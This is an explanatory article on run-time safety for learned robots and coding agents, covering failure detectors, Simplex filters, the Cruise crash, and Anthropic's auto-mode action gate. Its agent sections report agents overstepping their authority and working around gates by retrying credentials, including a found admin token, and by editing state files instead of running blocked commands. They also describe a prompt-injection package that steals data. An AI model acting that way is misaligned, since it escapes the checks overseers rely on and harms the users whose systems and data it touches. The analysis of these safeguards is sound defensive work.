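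Across three simulated and two physical tasks, an alarm that required both signals caught 91% of failures but went off in 35% of successful runs. An alarm that required either signal caught essentially all failures but went off in 95% of successful runs. With a stricter threshold, the alarm that required both signals caught 72% of failures and went off in 16% of successful runs.

Such an alarm is more useful on a robot that fails often, and could become a nuisance as the robot improves. If the robot fails half of 1,000 attempts, the 91% detector gives 455 correct alarms and 175 false ones. If it fails one attempt in ten, the detector gives 91 correct alarms and 315 false ones.

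### Failure detectors for general-purpose robots

The alarms above each serve a robot trained for one task, but a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, is meant to handle many tasks. According to *SAFE* (2025), such models succeed on as many as 80–90% of attempts at tasks they trained on, but only 30–60% at new ones. The paper's detector is a small network that uses the model's internal features to compute a failure score at each step, in under a millisecond.

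The usual measure of these detectors is ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing would score 50%. In simulation, the two versions of SAFE averaged 81–82% on tasks used in their training and 77–78% on tasks not used in training.

In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) retested SAFE with three training tasks instead of the original seven. On new tasks, one version scored 68% with a robot model called π0 and 55% with another called OpenVLA, down from about 73% with both in the original paper. The smaller training set probably explains part of the drop, though the experiments may differ in other ways. Ma and colleagues' own detector reached 82% with π0 but only 50–56% with OpenVLA, close to guessing.

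One difficulty is deciding when a failure begins. SAFE's training labels mark every moment of a failed run as failure, even those before anything went wrong. Ma and colleagues instead labelled some runs frame by frame and found that robots tended to repeat a useless grasp, freeze, or swing about without making progress. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) recommends separate detectors for erratic movement and stalled progress, but warns that combining their alarms may also combine their false alarms.

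SAFE uses conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold. The engineer records the scores of successful runs and sets the threshold so that no more than a chosen share of new successful runs, say 10%, should cross it. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee a limit on missed failures. The limit on false alarms holds only if the new runs resemble the recorded ones, so it does not cover unfamiliar situations.

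Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested this weakness by changing the objects, clutter, lighting and tasks. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. On a physical robot running π0, SAFE averaged 0.41 across a range of thresholds, and their own detector, trained and calibrated on deliberately varied runs, averaged 0.54. Predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73, because more than half the runs failed. A permanent alarm is useless in practice, but it is hard to recommend a detector that scores lower than a permanent alarm. With a different robot model, π0-FAST, their detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the permanent alarm.

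Some monitors have better results, but these need careful interpretation. One monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) catches 99% of failures with 3% false alarms. On a physical robot, the best monitor's ROC-AUC is 84%, with a 95% interval from 64% to 100%, and it raised a false alarm on one of only eight successful attempts (13%). *FailBench* (2026), which compares thirteen detectors on data from several sources, warns that a score from one benchmark reflects one robot, one family of tasks and one definition of failure. It attributes many errors to the difficulty of distinguishing an object's general movement from physical contact.

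These detectors seem good enough to slow or pause a robot where a pause does little harm. None of the results would justify removing another safeguard.

### What a software agent reads

A coding agent learns about its environment from text, such as query results, file contents, logs and resource names. These inputs serve as its sensors, and they can mislead it even when all of them are accurate.

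Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent queried the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to somebody else. A search for the closest name returns a job even if the right one has finished and is no longer listed. A safer procedure is to look up running jobs by owner, cancel the job if there is exactly one, and ask the user if there are none or several.

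Checking the age of data is the physical check that carries over best to software, and software can improve on it. A car can only predict where a cyclist has gone since the last scan, but many databases can check whether somebody has altered a record since the agent read it and reject the agent's change in the same step. An ordinary shell command to delete a file doesn't check whether the file has changed.

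In software, range checks test form and quantity, such as whether a job number has the right number of digits or whether a clean-up would remove five files or 5,000. Sudden changes are harder to judge than in physical systems because no laws of motion limit them. Data showing that a car moved 100 metres in a tenth of a second must be wrong, but a table may lose a million rows because of one legitimate command. An empty log, like an empty lidar scan, may mean that there was nothing to record or that the recording has stopped.

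Agreement between sources is often weaker evidence than it looks. The agent could confirm a job's owner on a dashboard, but if the dashboard copies its data from the cluster, any error in the cluster's records will appear in both. The user or the record of the command that started the job would be a more independent source.

Coding agents have no close equivalent to the robot detectors that flag unfamiliar situations. Those detectors learn from repeated runs of known tasks, whereas a coding agent's tasks vary widely and a dangerous input can look ordinary. Anthropic's examples of honest mistakes include an agent that assumes a shared resource is a test resource. This could happen with a database called "test-db", which would look the same after a live service started to depend on it.

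Text also brings problems that ordinary sensors don't have. It can contain hostile instructions, which Anthropic screens for before the agent reads a tool's output. A language model can also make up a job number. Anthropic's action gate can't distinguish an invented number from one returned by a query, because the company withholds tool results from the gate to keep hostile text from influencing its decisions. A simple program could probably catch some invented numbers by checking that each one appears in an earlier query result. It would still accept the number of a colleague's job, because that number appears in the results too.

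## Limit a machine's movements and give it a safe fallback

Some bad sensor data will pass every check, and a robot's main controller can still command a bad movement when the data is good. Engineers therefore place a simpler program between the controller and the motors to override commands that would leave the machine unable to avoid harm. They call this run-time assurance.

The F-16 fighter has such a system, called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The main controller in that case was a person, but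 the same arrangement can protect against a neural network's mistakes, because the monitor needs only the machine's state and the command, regardless of how the controller produced it.

### A monitor, a backup and a rule for switching

The oldest and simplest version is the Simplex architecture. It has a main controller that does the job well but that nobody has verified for every situation, a run-time monitor, and a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified. In each control cycle:

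1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state the machine would be in after carrying it out.
3. If the backup could still keep the machine safe from that state, the command goes to the motors.
4. If it couldn't, the backup takes over immediately, while it still can.

The test in step 3 is stricter than checking that nothing has gone wrong yet, because the monitor has to keep the machine in states from which the backup works. There are always fewer of these than states without a collision. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything but can no longer brake in time.

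Engineers also need a rule for when the backup returns control to the main controller. If it does so as soon as the danger clears, the main controller may steer the machine straight back toward the same obstacle, and the machine will jerk as control switches back and forth, a problem called chatter. A latched design keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time passing or a person approving the restart. Latching makes the motion smoother but can leave the machine idle for longer.

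The main attraction is that engineers can replace the neural network without repeating the whole safety proof, since the proof covers only the monitor, the backup and the switch. But in slides on the Collins taxiing demonstration, Cofer asks whether anyone can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. This is probably possible for a warehouse robot that can brake in a straight line. It is much less clear for a car in traffic, where a good backup needs a lot of information about the road.

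### When the robot has to brake

Suppose a warehouse robot is heading for a shelf at speed *v*, and its backup brakes in a straight line. A delay *t* passes before the brakes act. It includes the wait for the monitor's next check, the computing time and the mechanical lag, and the robot travels *v* × *t* during it. The robot then slows at a steady rate *b*, which takes *v* ÷ *b* seconds. Its average speed while braking is half of *v*, so it travels another *v*² ÷ (2*b*):

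switching distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2 × *b*)

At 2 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 2 m/s², the robot travels 0.4 metres during the delay and 1.0 metre while braking, so it needs 1.4 metres to stop. With a delay of 0.7 seconds, it needs 2.4 metres. The monitor must switch to the fallback before the gap is smaller than the stopping distance.

If a person is walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, they cover 1.9 metres in the 1.2 seconds the robot takes to stop in the first case, so the distance needed rises to about 3.3 metres.

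| Robot's speed | Delay | Braking | Obstacle | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 0.2 s | 2 m/s² | Shelf | 1.4 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.7 s | 2 m/s² | Shelf | 2.4 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.2 s | 2 m/s² | Person walking towards it | 3.3 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.7 s | 2 m/s² | Person walking towards it | 5.1 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.2 s | 1 m/s² (slippery floor) | Person walking towards it | 5.9 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.2 s | 2 m/s² | Person walking towards it | 1.6 m |

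A monitor set for dry-floor braking would switch to the fallback far too late on a slippery floor. Halving the robot's speed more than halves its stopping distance, so a speed limit near people is one of the easiest protections to add.

The formula also assumes that the robot's speed stays constant during the delay, but an unverified controller might be accelerating the robot. If it accelerates at 1 m/s² for the 0.2 seconds, the robot needs about 1.6 metres to stop before the shelf, so a monitor set to 1.4 metres would brake too late. A careful engineer calculates the distance for the worst command the main controller could give, then adds the sensor's error in measuring the gap.

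### Adjusting a command instead of replacing it

Full braking is abrupt and often more than the situation needs. Some systems use a filter that alters the command as little as possible. The engineers choose a quantity *h* that measures the safety margin, which is positive while the machine is safe and zero at the limit. The filter accepts only commands that satisfy:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α × *h*

Here d*h*/d*t* is how fast the margin is changing, and α is a positive number that the engineers choose (the general theory allows an increasing function of *h* in place of α × *h*). The margin may shrink no faster than a rate proportional to what is left of it, so at the limit it may not shrink at all. If the machine always has a command available that satisfies the condition, *h* is called a control barrier function. The filter picks the permitted command closest to the one the main controller proposed,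 so a proposed command that already satisfies the condition passes through unchanged.

For the warehouse robot, let *h* be the gap between the robot and a line just in front of the shelf. The gap shrinks at the robot's speed, so the condition becomes *v* ≤ α × *h*. If α is 1 per second, the robot may travel at 2 m/s at 2 metres, 1 m/s at 1 metre, and 0.1 m/s at 10 centimetres. If we ignore the delay, the Simplex robot could stay at 2 m/s until it was 1 metre away, then brake as hard as possible. The filter starts slowing the robot earlier and does so gradually.

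The robot's brakes limit how large α can be. With α at 1, the robot has to slow at 2 m/s² when the filter first acts, which is the most its brakes can do. With α at 2, it could hold its speed until it was 1 metre away, but it would then have to slow at 4 m/s². No available command would satisfy the condition, so the guarantee would be lost.

### Proofs and simulations for aircraft

A verified backup is hard to build for a machine that can't stay safe just by stopping. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that doesn't need one. Its backup is an unverified planner that takes the main controller's next command and extends it into a complete escape plan. A decision module simulates the plan and accepts it only if the machine would stay safe indefinitely. If the plan fails, or the simulation takes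 too long, the machine follows the last plan that passed. As long as the machine starts with a checked plan, it always has one to fall back on.

They tested this on simulated F-16s that all flew towards the centre of a circle. The backup planner used neural networks compressed from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. When three aircraft used those networks directly, two passed within 175 feet of each other, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart.

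In the four-aircraft test, both versions were safe, but Black-Box Simplex diverted the aircraft less from their routes because it let them come within 1,600 feet of each other, while the original system kept them at least 5,342 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, two collided under the original system, while Black-Box Simplex kept them all at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

A margin of only half a foot was enough in the simulation, even at 807 feet per second, because the decision module predicted the aircraft's paths with the same model that moved them. Real aircraft would differ from the model, so the module would have to check a range of possible paths. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven simulated ground robots, and each check took about two milliseconds, but they didn't do it for the F-16s. Computing speed could also be a problem. Their F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than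 real time for each aircraft. At that rate, a single processor handling fifteen aircraft could predict only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions.

At NASA, Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, to establish when the Simplex rule is sound. Their rule has three conditions:

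- The system starts in a safe state, with either the monitor's condition satisfied or the backup able to take over.
- Whatever the main controller does between two checks, the system stays safe, and if the monitor's condition fails, the backup can still take over.
- Once the backup takes over, it keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

They applied the rule to drones that follow another drone, dodge an oncoming one, or stay inside a fixed area. In the dodging example, the drone must start moving sideways early enough to get clear before the two meet. Suppose it needs 10 metres of clearance, can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², and has a monitor that checks every half second. If both drones fly at up to 15 m/s, their formula has the drone switch to its fallback when the two are 85 metres apart.

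The formula printed for the following example seems to contain a mistake, because it gives a shorter distance when the delay is longer. With the warehouse robot's figures, it gives 0.96 metres for a delay of 0.2 seconds and 0.51 metres for 0.7 seconds, and both are less than the robot needs to stop. This may be only a misprint, but anyone who wants to use the result should take the formula from the proof files NASA has published. Even when the proof has been checked, the monitor can still be wrong if someone copies the wrong number into it.

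The Collins demonstration came closer to operating conditions, though Cofer's slides give no numerical results. The system could halt the aircraft as well as slow it. It predicted where the aircraft would stop and chose to slow it when that left enough room, because an unnecessary halt on a runway is itself dangerous. The engineers also ran a noon test of a network trained only on afternoon images, and the monitor again had to intervene. Software used a formal specification to generate the parts that choose between monitors and commands, along with a proof that those parts match the specification.

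### Filters on general-purpose robot arms

Since 2025, researchers have put barrier filters on robots driven by vision-language-action models. The filter needs the obstacle's location, so most of the work is extracting its shape from camera images.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to name the object a robot arm is most likely to hit. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth measurements give its position. The software wraps the object in an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere), puts another around the robot's hand, and filters commands to keep the two apart. In 1,600 simulated attempts at household tasks with an obstacle near the target or in the arm's path, the share without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%.

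The robot also finished more tasks, 67.5% compared with 57.8%, because it was less often blocked by obstacles it had knocked over. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues suggest that dodging can put the arm in positions that are rare in the model's training data, such as unusually high above the table, and that the model then can't continue the task.

They also prove that the hand can't hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids completely enclose both. Yet 31% of the attempts ended in a collision. The software sometimes picked the wrong obstacle, misplaced it or made it too small. The proof also covers only the hand, so other parts of the arm could still hit things.

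*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extended the protection to the wrist and forearm and tracked obstacles as they moved. Across six patterns of motion in simulation, collisions fell from 65.6% of attempts to 27.3%. The definition of a collision was strict and included any attempt that displaced the obstacle by more than a millimetre. The simulator recorded the robot touching the obstacle in 13.2% of attempts, down from 53.9%. The robot finished the task without a collision in 50.4% of attempts, up from 29.4%.

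Better vision would prevent few of the collisions that the filter misses. In the pattern where the obstacle moved furthest, 46.0% of attempts ended in a collision without the filter and 22.4% with it. When Agarwal gave the filter the obstacle's exact shape and motion, which no real robot would have, 18.4% still ended in a collision. These remaining collisions must have other causes. For example, the upper arm has no protection, and the filter predicts the motion of the wrist and forearm only approximately.

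A physical robot arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task 11 times with the filter and 13 times without. The difference in contacts is large for such a small test, but a person moved the obstacle by hand, so its path may have varied between attempts. Hu and colleagues also tested a physical robot but reported no counts. On this evidence, a filter is well worth adding, but it does not make it safe for people to work within reach of the arm.

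### Stopping safely, and when not to stop

When a machine can't continue normally, it switches to a simpler behaviour called its fallback. For driverless vehicles, the fallback is meant to end in what SAE's J3016 standard calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue.

A car can fall back by braking in its lane, pulling over to the kerb, or driving on slowly to a car park. Getting out of traffic is usually better, but more of the system has to be working. A car that has lost its side cameras can still brake in its lane, but it can't safely change lanes. The fallback therefore has to depend on what has failed, and engineers should verify each option using only the equipment that would still work.

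Stopping can be dangerous, for example on a railway crossing, just past a blind bend or in a smoke-filled tunnel. A fallback that is fine for one car can block a city if hundreds of cars use it at once. This happened on a smaller scale when robotaxis stopped during a San Francisco blackout. Some machines can't stop. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that a fixed-wing aircraft could fly in safe circles instead, and a spacecraft could move to a safe orbit.

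An emergency stop is a separate control that lets a person halt the machine, usually with a red button. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three ways to stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, while category 2 leaves the power on afterwards. An emergency stop must use category 0 or 1, and the choice depends on what the machine does when it loses power. Category 0 suits a saw with a good brake but not an arm that would drop its load. If an arm has pinned someone against a wall, any kind of stop may leave them pinned, so rescuers also need a way to release the arm.

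### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), it then began to pull over with the woman trapped between its wheels and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

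Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before that car hit her. The robotaxi's software then misclassified its own collision with her as a side impact. Its response to a side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane, so it did that instead of making an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors from the same investigation. The software failed to detect where the woman was, and it misjudged both which part of the robotaxi had hit her and where the robotaxi itself was.

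On 7 November Cruise recalled the collision detection software. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) lists 950 affected units, all with the defect. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, quotes Cruise as saying that after some crashes the software could make a car "attempt to pull over out of traffic instead of remaining stationary".

The evidence has some weaknesses. Exponent's analysis came out with redactions (Koopman, 2024), alongside a longer report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on what Cruise knew and what it told regulators. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients include Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. But the technical account is damaging to Cruise, and it is consistent with the recall the company had already filed.

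California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise says one reason the department gave was that the company did not disclose in a meeting the morning after the crash that the car had moved forward and dragged the woman.

Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a minor side impact because it gets the car out of traffic. It was disastrous here because the software had assessed the situation incorrectly. One safer rule would be for the car to stay still after any collision until it or a remote worker has confirmed that nobody is underneath or in front. Most of the time this would only block a lane for a few minutes. The software could also have used its tracking data, which had included a pedestrian moments earlier. If a tracked pedestrian disappears from view at the moment of a collision, the car should respond as if the person may be underneath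 it.

### Where run-time assurance falls short

The Cruise car's fallback depended on the car's own perception, and many monitors have the same weakness. On Agarwal's physical robot, one external camera supplied images to both the robot's model and the filter, so bad images could cause errors in both (a common-cause failure). In simulation, the vision-language model gave the obstacle a plausible but wrong name in 6 of 624 attempts, and the filter then protected a different object. This mistake was too rare to show up in the average collision rate.

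A monitor with bad data can also create a new danger. If the F-16's navigation system failed, Auto GCAS could in principle roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore made it stay inactive when a system it depends on has failed. That is reasonable with a pilot on board, but a driverless car needs a fallback that works without the failed part.

Engineers can reduce missed dangers by making the monitor switch earlier, but this also causes more false alarms. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first among its requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from the pilots' choices that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before recovery became impossible. Hobbs and colleagues report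 one pilot's view that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. This supports ranking non-interference above collision prevention, because the system cannot protect pilots who have turned it off.

A robot arm's owner can switch off its filter, even though the arm itself can't. In Agarwal's tests with stationary obstacles, the share of attempts in which the arm avoided the obstacle but didn't finish the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9% when a filter guarded the hand, wrist and forearm. A factory that loses a fifth of its output this way will be tempted to loosen the limits. Anyone auditing a robot should check who can change the filter's settings and whether the current settings match the ones the engineers tested.

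When no safe command exists, Agarwal's filter logs the problem and carries out the robot's original command, so it stops protecting people in some of the most dangerous situations. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for such cases. Even when a collision is unavoidable, the backup can make it less severe. If a person steps out 1 metre in front of the warehouse robot, which needs 1.4 metres to stop, braking still cuts the speed at impact from 2 m/s to about 1.3 m/s and removes 60% of the robot's kinetic energy.

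Two safety limits can also conflict. An aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area may be unable to avoid both. One design that Hobbs and colleagues describe deals with the most critical danger first, so the aircraft would pull up and cross the boundary. Somebody has to set that order in advance, because there won't be time during the flight.

Some dangers have little to do with distance. A robot has to touch the cup it is picking up but not the one beside it, and a robot carrying hot soup has to keep the bowl level even if nothing is nearby. When a person is under a car, the gap is already zero and any movement may cause harm. Engineers can write some of these rules by hand, such as a tilt limit for open containers. For less predictable settings, *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites work by Brunke and colleagues that applies barrier filters to constraints based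 on what objects are and how they affect safety. If a learned model has to recognise the soup before the filter can apply the tilt limit, the protection is only as reliable as that model, even if the filter's mathematics is sound.

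## Check a software agent's actions before they run

Engineers cannot calculate whether a shell command is safe the way they calculate the robot's stopping distance. The same clean-up command can remove temporary files in one project and delete the source code in another. Engineers therefore use several defences in sequence. They give the agent narrow credentials, run it in an isolated workspace, set fixed rules for what it may do, check the remaining calls at an action gate, and prepare to undo whatever gets past the gate.

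Credentials and isolation come first because, unlike a gate, they don't require a judgment on each call. A well-trained model still needs them. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* warns that attackers can exploit such a model through a tool with too many permissions or an exposed environment.

### Why agents take harmful actions

Anthropic lists four causes of harmful actions by agents, including overeagerness and honest mistakes. An overeager agent understands the task but goes further than the user would approve. In the company's incident log, agents deleted branches on a shared git server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database. An agent can also make an honest mistake about what a command will affect, for example by treating a shared branch as its own.

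The other two causes are prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, and a model pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it didn't see the latter in practice, though it tests for it in every model it releases.

Overeagerness is hard to spot because each step looks like ordinary problem-solving. When a login fails, an agent might look for another way in, as an engineer might. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, describes a run in which an agent tried to clear a lock with a destructive administrative command. A gate blocked the attempt seven times while the agent tried several credentials, including an administrator's token it had found in a backup file. The agent reported all of this in its final message, which suggests that it wasn't trying to hide anything.

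### Narrow credentials and an isolated workspace

That agent could try the administrator's token only because someone had left it where the agent could read it. Giving an agent its own limited password achieves little if a more powerful one is stored in the project folder. Anyone setting up a coding agent should first search the workspace for stored secrets, then issue credentials that cover one task and expire soon after it ends.

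It also helps if the agent's account can't grant permissions. In a case Anthropic describes, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a cloud role with full administrative control. The action gate caught the mismatch. If the account had been unable to assign that role, the attempt would have failed even without a gate.

An isolated workspace, or sandbox, limits which files a program can change and which computers it can contact. The operating system enforces the limits, so they also apply to any script the agent runs. OpenAI runs its own coding agent, Codex, inside a sandbox with a managed network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox have no network access by default. According to Anthropic, the agent has to name the hosts a command needs, and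 approval opens those hosts for that command only.

Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic says that each new capability needs configuring and that anything requiring the network or the host machine breaks the isolation, so some developers turn off all checks instead. A sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it. An agent with write access to a project can wreck it, including work that nobody has committed to git.

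### Fixed rules for the clear cases

A fixed rule checks the text of a call for a pattern and then allows the call, blocks it, or sends it to a person. In Claude Code, a deny rule applies in every mode. Anthropic says that the program enforces these rules, while written instructions only influence what the model tries to do.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* compared instructions with enforcement in a test of four agents. Agents with a neutral instruction file and no gate crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. With the gate in place, it refused requests in 5 of 90 steps and let none of them through. The paper records "no verdict" for all of its planned comparisons, so these numbers can't show how much better enforcement is. They suggest such attempts are uncommon, so people can easily believe that instructions are working when nothing has tested them.

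People tend to write allow rules that are far too broad. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that pre-approves some shell commands. Anthropic puts rules that allow every shell command at 5%, and rules that allow any program in a language such as Python at another 43%. The two kinds of rule are almost equivalent, because a Python program can delete files or send data as easily as the shell can. Auto mode ignores such rules while it is on.

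Deny rules have the opposite weakness, because they match a command as written and there is usually another way to write it. A rule against one delete command won't catch a script that deletes the same file. Fixed rules therefore suit cases that a program can recognise reliably and limits that must hold throughout a long session. Other cases need some judgement of what the call would do.

### How auto mode judges a call

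Claude Code's auto mode sorts calls into three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and search, run immediately, as do calls that match a narrow allow rule.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the user can inspect them in git and reverse them.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, edits outside the project and the launching of subagents.

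The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. In the first stage, it outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. Most calls pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags a call, the model processes the same information again and writes out its reasoning before deciding. Running this slow second stage only on flagged calls saves money.

At both stages the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's own explanations. Anthropic removes these so that the agent can't lead the classifier to a wrong decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. Anthropic also tested a version without the user's messages, which missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

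In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for both stages. It measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and misses on 52 real overeager actions. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls and missed 6.6% of the overeager actions. With both stages, the false alarm rate fell to 0.4%, but the miss rate rose to 17%, because the second stage allowed some overeager actions that the first had flagged.

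The 17% miss rate is about nine misses in a sample of only 52 actions, so a standard 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. The full classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

### What the error rates mean in practice

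Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls and 10 of them are dangerous. With the March figures, the gate gives these results:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous calls stopped, of 10 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Dangerous calls missed, of 10 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Harmless calls blocked, of 9,990 | 849 | 40 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1 in 92 | 1 in 6 |

The gate stops about 8 dangerous calls, misses about 2 and blocks about 40 harmless ones. Most of its blocks are therefore mistakes, even though it's right about 99.6% of harmless calls, because harmless calls are so much more common. If *p* is the share of calls that are dangerous, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then:

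share of blocks that are correct = *p*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

If only one call in 10,000 is dangerous, the share of flagged calls that are dangerous drops to about 1 in 49. Likewise, a failure detector becomes a nuisance on a reliable robot because most of its alarms are false.

If one in a thousand calls is again dangerous, a company whose agents make a million calls would let about 170 dangerous ones through. How much harm they do depends on the other defences.

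### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks a call, Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent with a reason, and tells it to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry, without interrupting anyone. This makes 40 false alarms in 10,000 calls tolerable, which they wouldn't be if each one woke an engineer.

Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. The limits guard against an agent that keeps trying to reach the same result. If each attempt at a dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of twenty would succeed 98% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because the classifier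 will probably judge similar calls in a similar way, but repeated attempts clearly still help the agent.

During an unattended run, there is nobody to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent now keeps working. This is convenient for overnight jobs but seems a step backwards for safety, because somebody should look at an agent that has hit the limit. An operator who wants the run to stop has to arrange that separately.

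The gate can also fail to produce a decision, for example when the classifier's output is unreadable. Claude Code then blocks the call, which is the right default for a coding agent.

### Harder tests of the gate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests where the user's aim was clear but the target, scope or risk was not. The agents took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% interval 74% to 87%).

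The classifier missed some dangerous actions partly because it never reviews file edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all the actions. An agent that lacked the usual command for cleaning something up often edited the underlying state file instead, with much the same effect. Among the 160 actions the classifier did judge, it still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

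Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests, so they don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17% miss rate. The gate's miss rate probably depends on how clear the instructions are, so neither number applies to every team. A team that gives precise instructions may see a rate below 17%, while one that types "Clean this up" into a session with access to live servers could see a much higher one.

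Anthropic has since improved the classifier, using some of the synthetic attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted in real coding sessions. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. In another test, auto mode blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, far more than human reviewers did.

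Anthropic also paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no gate, so the result is much stronger evidence about the models than about the gate. The gate may have mattered more in OpenAI's product, where 19.03% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.83% with an automatic reviewer on. OpenAI had released a newer version of that reviewer by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

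The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, but notes that it still let 11% of the planted commands through. He also wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to use a second package, which secretly steals data, to fetch files before running the tests. Each step would look like normal setup work. He can't see how any version of auto mode would stop this, and prefers to keep the agent away from data and tools that could do harm.

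### Why consent is harder to judge than danger

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger, such as a deletion or a change to shared servers, but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history, even though tidying that history could be part of the cleanup.

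A classifier can often recognise danger from the command and its target. To judge consent, it has to determine what the user meant, how far the permission extends and whether it still applies. One earlier approval of a similar action isn't enough to establish consent. Anthropic says it has tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but has found no wording whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

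Under the current rules for auto mode, a user who wants to clear a block has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" doesn't clear the block because it doesn't name the branch. An approval normally covers one action. If the user says "Wait until I review before deploying", only the user can lift that condition, even if the agent believes the review has happened. However, Anthropic warns that such limits, unlike deny rules, can be lost when the harness condenses a long session, because the classifier reads them from the conversation each time it checks an action.

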